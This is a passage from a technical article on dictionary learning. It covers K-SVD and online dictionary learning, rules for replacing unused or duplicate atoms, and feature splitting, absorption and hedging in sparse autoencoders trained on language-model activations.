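The singular values are $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt2$, and the left singular vector for the larger one is $(1,0)$. K-SVD therefore turns the merged atom into one of the two true atoms in a single step, and the squared error falls from 2.5 to 2. MOD, which refits the atoms but keeps the old coefficients, would tilt the atom to the direction $(3,2)$ and reduce the error to 2.4. After the K-SVD step, the two signals along $(0,1)$ have a coefficient of zero, so another atom must represent them.

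K-SVD does not break up every merger. If the true atoms are orthogonal and both signals appear equally often, the two singular values are equal, and every direction in the plane fits equally well. If the atoms instead have a positive inner product, the even mixture has the largest singular value, so the update keeps it.

Each atom update in K-SVD uses the coefficients changed by the previous updates. Aharon and colleagues tried updating all atoms in parallel from the same old coefficients, but this gave worse dictionaries and typically took more than four times as many iterations. They also advise against repeating the atom updates without a new coding step, because each signal would keep using the same atoms and the algorithm would end in a local minimum.

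If the coding step always found the best code, K-SVD's error could never rise. Aharon and colleagues conclude that K-SVD would then converge to a local minimum, but a falling error only shows that the error converges. The dictionary could instead settle at a partial minimum. In practice, the coding step is approximate and can raise the error. Keeping a signal's old choice of atoms whenever the new one is worse prevents this, though Aharon and colleagues never needed to do so in their experiments.

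### Two safeguards

Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that K-SVD, like k-means, is prone to local minima, and they recommend two rules for replacing atoms. If few signals use an atom, relative to the number of atoms and signals, the algorithm replaces it with the worst-represented training signal, scaled to unit length. If the absolute inner product of two atoms exceeds a threshold, the algorithm replaces one of them in the same way.

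The search for that signal under the first rule leaves out the atom about to be replaced, because otherwise a signal that depends on this atom would seem well represented. Aharon and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that all atoms are equally important. Where some true atoms are rare, the rule could overwrite a correct atom. The long observation window in neuron resampling helps to avoid this mistake.

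The worst-represented signal is a good replacement atom when the dictionary contains a merger. In the earlier example, one learned atom is an even mixture of $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$. A signal with only one of the two has a squared error of about 0.5, while a signal that contains both with opposite signs has an error of about 2, because the mixture is at right angles to $\phi_2-\phi_3$. The worst-represented signals are therefore those that contain the missing direction, $\phi_2-\phi_3$, in full. If such a signal has six true atoms, its inner product with the missing direction is about 0.58, compared with about 0.09 for a typical random vector in 128 dimensions.

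The rule is less reliable on noisy data. No dictionary can represent a corrupted signal sparsely, so the worst-represented signal may be mostly noise.

### A test with 50 planted atoms

Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on a planted dictionary of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions. They generated 1,500 signals from three atoms each, so each atom appeared in about 90 signals. They ran the test without noise and with noise at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the signal's power. K-SVD started from a dictionary of training signals, used orthogonal matching pursuit with three coefficients per signal, and ran for up to 80 iterations. They counted a true atom as recovered if its absolute inner product with some learned atom was above 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 8 degrees.

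The K-SVD paper compares K-SVD with MOD and a Bayesian method over 50 trials at each noise level, and reports that K-SVD performed best. The Bayesian method came closer when the dictionary had only 30 atoms and the algorithms ran longer. The results show that K-SVD can recover planted atoms from a simple start, but no run omitted the two replacement rules, so the comparison doesn't measure how much they contributed.

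For photographs of faces, the K-SVD paper also set every entry of one atom to the same value, never updated that atom, and included it in every code. All other atoms therefore had zero mean. The fixed atom removed each patch's average brightness, much as centring removes the constant part of a language model's activations.

### Online dictionary learning

K-SVD needs all the training signals in every iteration. Online dictionary learning, which Mairal and colleagues introduced for larger data sets, processes one signal or a small batch at a time. For each signal $y$, it computes an L1 code $x$ with the current dictionary and adds the result to two running sums:

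$$A\leftarrow A+xx^\top,\qquad B\leftarrow B+yx^\top.$$

It then updates the atoms in turn. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ as the $j$-th columns of $A$ and $B$, the update is

$$u_j=d_j+\frac{1}{A_{jj}}\,(b_j-Da_j),\qquad d_j\leftarrow\frac{u_j}{\max(\|u_j\|_2,\,1)}.$$

The vector $b_j-Da_j$ is the sum of the residuals of all past signals, each multiplied by the signal's coefficient for atom $j$. The atom therefore moves towards what the dictionary fails to reconstruct in the signals that use it. The second formula shortens the atom if its length exceeds 1. One pass over the atoms per batch is enough in practice, because the dictionary changes little from one batch to the next.

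The algorithm stores the two sums instead of the signals. For 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, the sums have 60,000 entries in total, no matter how many signals the algorithm has processed. Storing 100,000 signals would take 10 million entries.

The sums include codes from early in training, when the dictionary was still poor. Mairal and colleagues suggest giving older codes less weight or dropping those from more than two passes ago, though they found the reweighting useful only with at least 100,000 signals.

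The update for atom $j$ divides by $A_{jj}$, the sum of the atom's squared coefficients, which is zero if no signal has used the atom. Mairal and colleagues write that every dictionary learning method sometimes produces atoms that are never or very seldom used, typically after a very bad initialization. They say the common remedy, replacing these atoms with randomly chosen training signals, solves the problem in most cases.

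For harder cases with strong regularisation, they suggest continuation, though they did not use it in their own experiments. Continuation starts with a small penalty weight $\lambda$ and gradually increases it. In an L1 code, an atom gets a non-zero coefficient only if its inner product with the residual reaches $\lambda$ in absolute value. A random unit atom in 100 dimensions has an inner product of about 0.1 with a signal of unit length, so at $\lambda=0.3$ it would rarely be used. At a much smaller $\lambda$, many atoms contribute to each code and can move towards useful directions before the penalty rises. Anthropic applies the same idea to autoencoders by increasing the penalty gradually during training.

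The proof that online dictionary learning converges to a stationary point does not cover unused or duplicate atoms. It assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $A$, divided by the number of signals, stays above a positive constant, but an unused atom makes this eigenvalue zero. The proof also assumes that the atoms active in any code are clearly linearly independent. This rules out exact duplicates, because two identical atoms reach the threshold $\lambda$ together. The proof covers only the basic algorithm, without the replacement step.

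### Replacement in current software

As of January 2026, the Python library scikit-learn includes a version of this replacement rule. The function that updates the dictionary first checks whether $A_{jj}$ exceeds $10^{-6}$. If it doesn't, the function replaces the atom with a random training signal plus noise and sets the atom's coefficients to zero. The noise is added to keep the coding step numerically stable, and its standard deviation is 1% of that of the signal's entries.

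A comment in the code describes the threshold as arbitrary but consistent with SPAMS, an older toolbox. The SPAMS documentation (Mairal, 2009) lists an option that automatically removes unused atoms and is on by default.

The threshold is so low that a single coefficient above 0.001 in the whole data set keeps an atom in place, even if the atom has merely memorised one signal. Suppose a replacement atom copies a signal made of six nearly orthogonal true atoms with coefficients of 1. The copy reproduces this signal with one coefficient of about 2.4, while the true atoms need six coefficients that add up to 6. The L1 penalty therefore favours the copy, even if it is not used for any other signal. $A_{jj}$ is then close to 6 when $\lambda$ is small, far above the threshold, so the update keeps the atom. The K-SVD rule, which compares an atom's use with the numbers of atoms and signals, could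 remove it.

A second weakness arises if the training signals have norms below 1. The function shortens long atoms but doesn't lengthen short ones, so a short new atom needs larger coefficients than a unit-norm atom would, which the L1 penalty discourages. Aharon and colleagues describe the same effect in an older Bayesian algorithm, where short atoms tended to be underused.

In the batch version of scikit-learn, the replacement rule also helps initialize the dictionary. By default, the starting atoms come from a singular value decomposition of the data, which gives at most one atom per dimension. The code fills the remaining places with zero vectors. These cannot help represent any signal, so the first update replaces them all with random training signals. With 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, at least 1,792 atoms would be initialized this way.

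The update function never compares atoms with one another, so it leaves duplicates in place as long as signals use them.

### Four replacement rules on image patches

Whether the choice of the new atom matters is an empirical question. Irofti (2016), in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, tested it on 2,048 image patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with up to eight atoms per patch and 50 iterations. The comparison covered four ways of dealing with unused atoms:

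- leaving them alone
- replacing each with a new random vector during the atom updates
- replacing each with the worst-represented signal during the atom updates
- replacing them all with badly represented signals after each round of updates

The table gives the root mean square error of K-SVD per pixel, in thousandths and averaged over ten runs.

| Atoms | No replacement | Random vector | Worst signal, during updates | Worst signals, after updates |
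|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.4 | 26.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| 192 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 256 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| 384 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 512 | 25.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |

Irofti observed that once an atom fell out of use in K-SVD, the coding step never selected it again. Without replacement, K-SVD gained little from a larger dictionary. Its error with 512 atoms and no replacement was higher than its error with 128 atoms when the worst-represented signals replaced unused atoms. Replacing unused atoms with random vectors reduced the error by 9% with 128 atoms and by 31% with 512. Replacing them with badly represented signals after the updates reduced it by 34% and 57%.

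Two algorithms closely related to K-SVD gave almost the same results, but a third, NSGK, did not. With 512 atoms, its error was 16.8 without replacement, 18.0 with the worst signal inserted during the updates, and 12.1 with replacement after the updates. NSGK's update takes into account how much the atoms and coefficients have changed since the last step. Replacing an atom during the updates makes that change very large, which may be why the error rose, though Irofti did not test this explanation.

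These figures probably overstate the benefit of worst-signal replacement, because they measure error on the training patches. With 512 atoms, there is one atom for every four patches, and an atom that copies a badly represented patch reduces that patch's error to zero even if it is useless for any other image. A test on new patches would show how much of the gain comes from memorising. The results also don't include the number of unused atoms, so, as with resampling in autoencoders, it is unclear whether replacement improved the other atoms or only brought unused ones into use.

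### Why a random replacement converges slowly

Replacing an unused atom only adds a direction, but replacing a duplicate should also help split the merged atom that usually accompanies it. Pali and Schnass explain why a random vector does this slowly. In the example from the earlier section, the learned dictionary contains $\phi_1$ twice and $(\phi_2+\phi_3)/\sqrt2$ in place of $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$. Suppose we replace one copy of $\phi_1$ with a random unit vector.

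With 192 atoms in 128 dimensions, this vector's absolute inner product with any true atom is unlikely to exceed $\sqrt{2\log(2\cdot192)/128}$, or about 0.31. The merged atom has an inner product of about 0.71 with both $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$, and each correct atom has an inner product of 1 with the true atom it matches. Thresholding therefore almost always selects the merged atom or a correct atom instead of the new one.

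The new atom has a chance of being selected only when a signal contains $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ with opposite signs, because no learned atom represents that part of the signal. With six atoms per signal, this happens in only about 49 of 120,000 signals. Even then, thresholding may select another atom that is closer to $\phi_2-\phi_3$.

Once thresholding selects the new atom for such a signal, the residual is close to $\phi_2-\phi_3$ or its negative, so the update moves the atom almost all the way to that direction. The new atom then has an absolute inner product of about 0.71 with both $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$, as the merged atom does, so thresholding can select either of them for a signal that contains $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$. A small imbalance makes one more likely to be selected for $\phi_2$ and the other for $\phi_3$. The next updates increase the imbalance, and after only a few iterations each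 represents one true atom.

A new atom therefore improves most slowly at the beginning. It is even slower when the signals contain noise or the other atoms have not yet converged, because thresholding then selects the new atom by mistake at least as often as correctly.

### Learning candidates from the residuals

The missing direction is rare in the signals but common in the residuals. Whenever a signal contains $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$ but not both, the residual is close to $(\phi_2-\phi_3)/2$ or its negative. This is the case for about 7,300 of 120,000 signals, roughly 150 times as many as contain the two atoms with opposite signs. Pali and Schnass therefore learn replacement atoms from the residuals while ITKrM is running:

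1. Start with a few random unit vectors as candidates. The tests used five.
2. For each signal, find the candidate $\gamma$ with the largest absolute inner product with the residual $a$, and add $\mathrm{sign}(\langle\gamma,a\rangle)\,a$ to that candidate's sum.
3. After every fifth of the signals in an iteration, scale the sums to unit length. These are the new candidates.
4. At the end of the iteration, search the dictionary for pairs of atoms whose absolute inner product exceeds a threshold $\mu_{\max}$, and combine each pair into one atom.
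5. Discard any candidate that is too close to a remaining atom, and put the best of the others in the free place.
6. If candidates are left over, use them to replace unused atoms.

The second step is a form of dictionary learning with one atom per signal. The sign matters because the residuals point along $\phi_2-\phi_3$ and $\phi_3-\phi_2$ equally often and would otherwise cancel. The method also works before a merger has formed. If the dictionary contains $\phi_1$ twice and lacks $\phi_2$, the residuals point along $\phi_2$, and a candidate can learn it directly.

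There are three ways to combine a pair of close atoms. The first is to average them, which works well if both are equally good estimates. But if one atom already equals $\phi_1$ and the other has an inner product of 0.7 with it, averaging replaces the correct atom with one whose inner product with $\phi_1$ is only 0.92. The second is to delete the atom that fewer signals use, because thresholding should select the better estimate more often. The third is to merge the two with weights proportional to their use. In the example above, if the correct atom is used nine times as often as the other, the merged atom has an inner product of 0.997 with $\phi_1$.

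Noise also makes it harder to choose among the candidates, because even a residual that contains only noise goes to one of them. With five candidates and 120,000 signals, each would receive more than 20,000 residuals, and the good candidate would receive only a few thousand more than the others. Pali and Schnass therefore count a residual only if its absolute inner product with the candidate is at least $\tau\|a\|$, with $\tau=\sqrt{2\log(2m)/n}$ for $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions. Pure noise passes this threshold with probability at most $1/m$. In their main experiment, noise would add at most about 625 to a candidate's count, while a candidate that points in the missing direction would reach about 3,750.

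Learning the candidates from many residuals also makes them less sensitive to outliers. Under the worst-signal rule, a single corrupted signal can become the new atom, but here it is only one of thousands of terms in a sum.

### Recovery with 192 atoms

Pali and Schnass compared candidate replacement with random replacement and no replacement on a planted dictionary of 192 random atoms in 128 dimensions. Most signals combined six atoms with similar coefficients and some noise, and 5% were pure noise. They gave ITKrM the correct number of atoms and 120,000 new signals in each iteration. They averaged the results over 20 random starts and counted a true atom as recovered if its absolute inner product with a learned atom was at least 0.99.

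After 100 iterations, about 1% of the atoms were still missing in runs without replacement and about 0.1% in runs with random replacement. With candidates, every run recovered the whole dictionary within 55 iterations, for all three values of $\mu_{\max}$ (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and all three ways of combining atoms.

One percent of 192 atoms is about two per run, which is what a single merger would cause. The number of replacements supports this reading, since ITKrM replaced an average of only 0.8 atoms per run at $\mu_{\max}=0.9$, or roughly one duplicate. The advantage of candidates over random vectors was therefore small in absolute terms, because 0.1% amounts to about four missing atoms over all 20 runs, and the greater benefit of using candidates was speed.

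Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 increased replacements from about 3.8 per run to 16. Most of the atoms replaced at 0.5 would presumably have separated on their own. With candidates, the extra replacements did no harm and sped up recovery. With random vectors, the higher thresholds worked slightly better, because a low threshold can discard an atom that is still moving toward a missing true atom and put a useless vector in its place.

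The rule for unused atoms was never triggered in these trials. ITKrM failed to recover some atoms because of duplicates, so a rule that replaces only unused atoms would have made no difference.

Irofti found the opposite on image patches, where replacing unused atoms made a large difference. In the planted test, all true atoms were equally common, their signs were random and every iteration had plenty of new signals, so every learned atom had something to fit. Image patches have none of these advantages, and 2,048 of them may leave many of 512 atoms unused. Which fault is more common therefore depends on the data, so a general repair has to check for both.

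The same approach works with K-SVD. *The Adaptive Dictionary Learning Toolbox*, by Rusu and Schnass, combines candidates learned from the residuals with both the K-SVD and the ITKrM update, and with either thresholding or orthogonal matching pursuit for coding. Its examples also set numerical thresholds for conditions that the original K-SVD rules left vague. They replace atoms whose absolute inner product with another atom exceeds 0.7 and atoms used in fewer than 50 of 10,000 signals. With 192 atoms and six per signal, the average atom would appear in about 310 signals, so the usage threshold is about a sixth of the average.

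### When the settings cause the fault

Replacing atoms cannot remove a merger that the settings make unavoidable. If the dictionary has one atom fewer than the true one, Pali and Schnass think the best one can hope for is to recover all but two of the true atoms, plus an even mixture of those two. The merged atom is then part of a good solution, and the only way to split it into the two true ones is to add an atom.

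The wrong sparsity level can also create false solutions. If noiseless signals contain $k$ true atoms each but the algorithm may use $k+1$, any two true atoms can be replaced with two different mixtures of the pair. A signal that contains only one of the two atoms then needs both mixtures, but the extra coefficient allows for that, so the wrong dictionary reproduces every signal exactly and ITKrM leaves it unchanged. If the algorithm may use only $k-1$ atoms, replacing a true atom with a random vector gives another fixed point. When the atoms are orthogonal and the coefficients are equal, this dictionary has the same error as the true one. Noise, unequal coefficients or overlap between the atoms usually give the true dictionary the advantage.

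In a second test, half of the signals contained six atoms and the rest four or eight. Candidate replacement recovered every atom whether ITKrM used four, six or eight atoms per signal. With four, it needed about 30 iterations, compared with 65 and 75 for the higher settings, but the recovered atoms were less accurate. They were 0.032 from the true atoms on average, compared with about 0.025 for the other two.

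This suggests starting with few atoms per signal and allowing more later. Pali and Schnass do this in an adaptive version of ITKrM that also adds and removes atoms. It recovers planted dictionaries without being given their size or sparsity. The version by Rusu and Schnass starts by using one atom per signal, with as many atoms in the dictionary as the signals have dimensions. It found the correct dictionary and size with all four combinations of update and coding step.

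Continuation goes in the other direction, from dense codes to sparse ones. Starting with dense codes gives every atom a chance to learn, which helps prevent unused atoms, but it also permits the mixtures just described. Starting with sparse codes discourages those mixtures but leaves more atoms unused. None of these experiments compares the two orders directly.

### Atom replacement and neuron resampling

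Neuron resampling is closest to the first K-SVD rule, since both replace a barely used atom with an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

AuxK and ghost gradients partly resemble the candidate method, since they also train spare directions on the residual. But they train only dead latents, so they don't replace a duplicate that still fires, no matter how little it adds to the reconstruction.

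Standard resampling misses such duplicates for the same reason. Suppose two latents have the same encoder vector, bias and atom, and each contributes half of the required output. Together they give the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as a single latent at full strength. Both fire regularly, so neither counts as dead. In a TopK autoencoder, the pair also uses two of the $k$ places on every input where it fires.

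A check like the second K-SVD rule would find these pairs with little compute. Comparing all pairs of $m$ atoms takes about as many multiplications as running the encoder on $m/2$ inputs, which for 131,072 latents is 65,536 inputs, or 16 batches of 4,096. Deciding what to do with the pairs is harder. In planted data with nearly orthogonal atoms, two learned atoms with an inner product of 0.9 are almost certainly estimates of the same true atom. But in a language model, two such atoms might represent related features, and removing one could make the dictionary worse.

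| Method | What triggers a replacement | Source of the new direction | Treatment of duplicates | Encoder reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, Aharon and colleagues | Too few signals use the atom, or two atoms are too close | Worst-represented training signal | Replaces one of the pair | No encoder |
| Online learning, Mairal and colleagues | Signals never or very seldom use the atom | Random training signal | No rule | No encoder |
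| Candidate replacement, Pali and Schnass | Two atoms are too close, or an atom is unused | Candidate learned from the residuals | Combines the pair and inserts a candidate | No encoder |
| Neuron resampling, Bricken and colleagues | Latent has not fired for 12,500 steps | Random input, with a preference for high loss | No rule, so duplicates that fire remain | New encoder vector at a fifth of the average length, bias set to zero, Adam's averages reset |

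## Feature splitting and absorption: failed search or preferred solution

Replacing atoms or resampling latents helps only if the dictionary we want has a lower loss than the one training found. For feature splitting and feature absorption, two common faults of sparse autoencoders, the dictionary we want often has a higher loss.

In feature splitting, one latent of a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger autoencoder, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

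Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to the first letter of a word, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In one autoencoder, the letter L had two latents, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Using both latents in a classifier instead of one raised its F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The two latents together still cover the concept, and both are easy to identify.

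Absorption is more misleading. A general latent does not fire on some inputs where it should, because the atom of a more specific latent already contains the general direction. In another Gemma Scope autoencoder, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but the specific latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

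Chanin and colleagues checked that the language model used this contribution. When they switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less confident that the word starts with S. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom before switching the latent off, the effect was no longer significant. Someone who inspected only the general latent would probably conclude that it detects all words starting with S and miss the exceptions.

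### Comparing the losses

The first section's test for a failed search, which compares the learned dictionary's loss with that of the wanted one, also applies here. If the wanted dictionary has the higher loss, a better search would be even less likely to find it.

Take a parent feature and a child feature with orthogonal unit directions $p$ and $c$. The child occurs in half of the parent's inputs and never without the parent, and all coefficients are 1. The inputs are therefore $p$ and $p+c$, equally often. Two dictionaries reproduce them exactly:

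| | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ |
| Coefficients for input $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Coefficients for input $p+c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average L1 norm | 1.5 | 1.21 |

The absorbing dictionary is better by both measures of sparsity. No dictionary of any size gives a lower L1 norm on these inputs. By the triangle inequality, the coefficients that reproduce an input with unit atoms must add up to at least the input's length. The absorbing dictionary reaches this limit on both inputs. The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, so the reconstruction is not quite exact, but the ranking stays the same. For $\lambda=0.1$, the average loss is 0.146 with the true dictionary and 0.118 with the absorbing one.

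Gradient descent has no barrier to cross on the way. Let the child's atom point along $c+\delta p$ and the parent's encoder vector along $p-\delta c$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, suitably scaled encoder vectors still give an exact reconstruction. On the input $p+c$, the two coefficients add up to

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, but they let the child's atom grow longer than 1. This exaggerates the saving, because a longer atom needs a smaller coefficient. In the example, their version would lower the average L1 norm to 1.

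TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still reduce their reconstruction error. With $k=1$, the true dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 on half of the inputs, while the absorbing one leaves none. Both are exact with $k=2$ in this small example, but in a larger dictionary absorption frees a place among the top $k$ for another feature. Chanin and colleagues observed this with BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch. With 12 features and $k=2$, BatchTopK clearly absorbed the one parent feature.

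### Less tidy data

Real features vary in strength, and few are perfectly nested. Chanin and colleagues tested both complications with four orthogonal features and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent feature.

They then let the parent's strength vary. A single atom fixes the ratio of parent to child, so the parent's latent made up the difference. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at only 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent stopped firing. In another test, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, absorption was weaker, and the parent's latent still fired at 0.67 when both features were present. Checking only whether the parent's latent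 fires would miss these partial cases.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption when three things held for a word:

- A linear classifier could identify the first letter, but the letter's main latents were all silent.
- Another latent affected the model's answer far more than any other.
- That latent's atom pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Both trends are consistent with the explanation that the training objective favors absorption. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one active latent instead of two.

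These trends don't prove that absorption lowers the loss in every case, because nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model. One could test individual cases by removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's atom, letting the general latent fire on "short", and recomputing the loss.

### What Theorem 3.8 covers

Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently, as a partial minimum in which training gets stuck. In their example, one latent should fire on all dogs, but instead one fires only on border collies and another on the three remaining breeds.

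Their Theorem 3.8 assumes an encoder in which each parent latent fires on exactly its own sub-concepts. For any parent, there is then another encoder in which one sub-concept has its own latent and the parent latent fires only on the others. The proof raises the parent latent's threshold until it stops firing on the sub-concept with the weakest response, then adds a latent for that sub-concept.

The theorem shows that an encoder can produce the absorbing pattern, but not that training will reach it or stay there. Tang and colleagues rely on their theorem about partial minima for the claim about training, but that theorem does not hold as stated when the features have unequal weights.

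Their loss also omits what drives absorption in the worked example. It has no sparsity penalty, and it treats each feature separately, so a parent and child never appear together and absorption cannot reduce the number of nonzero coefficients. Giving border collies their own latent actually lowers this loss. If the four breeds have orthogonal directions and each have weight 1, the loss is 3 with one shared latent, 2 with a separate latent for collies, and 0 with four separate latents. The absorbing pattern is therefore closer to the optimum than the single dog latent that Tang and colleagues treat as ideal.

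The two explanations suggest different remedies. If absorption were a poor local optimum, resampling or restarting from a new initialization might help the autoencoder escape it. In the worked example, neither would help for long, because the loss decreases from the true dictionary towards the absorbing one. For features that occur together under a sparsity constraint, the explanation that the objective itself favours absorption is much better supported.

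### More atoms than the data need

Classical dictionary learning has a close counterpart. If the learned dictionary can have one more atom than the true one, then according to Pali and Schnass the most useful addition is an even mixture of two atoms that often occur together, because some signals then need one fewer atom.

The mixture can also make the estimates of the two true atoms less accurate, because when a signal contains both in the matching proportion, thresholding picks the mixture and may leave out one of them. A rule that replaces any atom whose inner product with another exceeds 0.7 would remove the mixture, since its inner product with each of the two atoms is at least 0.71. But the dictionary is already complete, so the rule can only replace the mixture with another useless atom.

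Pali and Schnass tested their adaptive algorithm on signals with about ten atoms each. With the most lenient rule for keeping atoms and a large starting dictionary, the learned dictionary was 1.5 times too large. Only about half of the true atoms had a match with an inner product of at least 0.99, but almost all the others had one above 0.98, so the surplus atoms mostly made the matches less precise.

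With more spare atoms, mixtures can replace the true atoms entirely. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six atoms can represent them, with two active per object. Nine atoms can instead represent each combination, such as "blue square", with one active per object. If the six original directions are orthogonal, the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41 with nine atoms, as it did for the input $p+c$. Colour and shape are independent, so this kind of composition doesn't require a parent and a child.

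The best dictionary therefore depends on its size. Leask and colleagues asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be broken down further.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two from Gemma Scope. For GPT-2, they classed a latent from the larger autoencoder as new if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom of the smaller one. Adding new latents tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information entirely. The remaining latents tended to make the reconstruction worse when added, because they repeated information that was already there, so they had to replace their counterparts in the smaller autoencoder.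 Adding and swapping latents step by step took the autoencoder from 768 latents to 12,288, and both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

For the last condition, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It broke down an "Einstein" latent into parts representing scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A sparse autoencoder will return some decomposition of almost any set of vectors, so the decomposition alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the parts were often interpretable and resembled latents of smaller autoencoders.

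Small dictionaries thus miss features, while large ones contain features that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They leave open whether such a set exists. If it doesn't, feature splitting isn't an error that a better optimiser could correct.

### Fewer atoms than the data need

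The loss also favours mixtures when the dictionary is too small to represent every feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe how a latent that should represent one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. They call this feature hedging.

In the simplest case studied by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, one latent represents two orthogonal features. The first feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%. An atom that points exactly along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the atom about 17 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.07. The researchers found that the loss has a single minimum between the two directions and that an L1 penalty did not move it. A mixture of the two features is therefore the best solution for one latent.

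When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly, and the shared decoder bias $b_d$ captured the average contribution of the second. When they tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging, because a latent with a component of the second feature also fires, and incurs the penalty, when only that feature is present.

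Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but can increase absorption. Adding a second latent removes the need for hedging, but it also makes absorption possible if the features are nested. Narrowing the dictionary to avoid absorption would bring hedging back.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its atom that a new latent now represents. They measured how much the two versions of each old atom differed along the new atoms, and subtracted the same measurement made with random atoms in place of the new ones.

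This measure was much higher for autoencoders with at most 4,096 latents than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. A single latent added to an autoencoder with 8,192 came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

The measure may overstate hedging somewhat, because random atoms may be too low a baseline. Learned atoms mostly point in directions where the data vary, and accidental differences between two training runs probably do too, but random atoms don't.

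Growing the dictionary removes hedging only if training can use the new atoms. Pali and Schnass report that their adaptive algorithm fails badly at this when each signal contains exactly one atom and the starting dictionary is too small. Some learned atoms are then mixtures of two true atoms, $\phi_i+\phi_j$, and the atom to add, found from the residuals, is $\phi_i-\phi_j$. If the true atoms have an inner product of 0.2, each has an inner product of 0.77 with the normalised mixture but only 0.63 with the new atom. Thresholding therefore always selects the mixture, and the new atom never improves. The mixture was part of the best solution while the dictionary was too small, but keeping it once there is room for another atom is a failure of the search, because separate atoms would have no error.

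### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary of the right size can have the wrong optimum if L0, the average number of latents that fire per token, is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find in *Sparse but Wrong* that if L0 is too low, an autoencoder mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction.

For example, suppose one feature occurs alone in 10% of inputs, a second orthogonal feature occurs alone in another 10%, and both occur together in 5%. The dictionary has two atoms, but only one may be active per input. The true atoms leave an average squared error of 0.05, because one feature is missing whenever both are present. If one atom stays in place and the other turns 22.5 degrees towards it, the error falls to about 0.029. If two atoms could be active at once, the true atoms would have no error, so mixing the features would not reduce it.

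Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that too high an L0 leads to degenerate solutions that also mix features. The classical counterpart is the false solution from the previous section, in which allowing one more coefficient than necessary lets two mixtures replace two true atoms. The true and false dictionaries have the same loss, so the starting point determines which one training finds.

An autoencoder has somewhat less freedom because its latents cannot be negative. Two learned atoms that lie between the true atoms cannot represent either one with positive coefficients, but two that have rotated away from each other can represent both if the autoencoder can use two latents where one should be enough.

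Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure to help find the right L0. It worked in their synthetic tests, and on language models it gave about the same L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

However, a single L0 may not suit every feature. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents for first letters were most accurate on average at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. At a low L0, the latents missed many words but gave few false alarms, and at a high L0 they did the reverse. The best L0 also differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest one tested.

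### Changing the objective

If the objective favours the wrong dictionary, the remedy is to change the objective. Matryoshka autoencoders do this by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input without the rest. They add up the losses of several nested groups of latents:

$$L=\sum_m\beta_m\Big(\|y-\hat y_m\|_2^2+\lambda\|f_{1:m}\|_1\Big),$$

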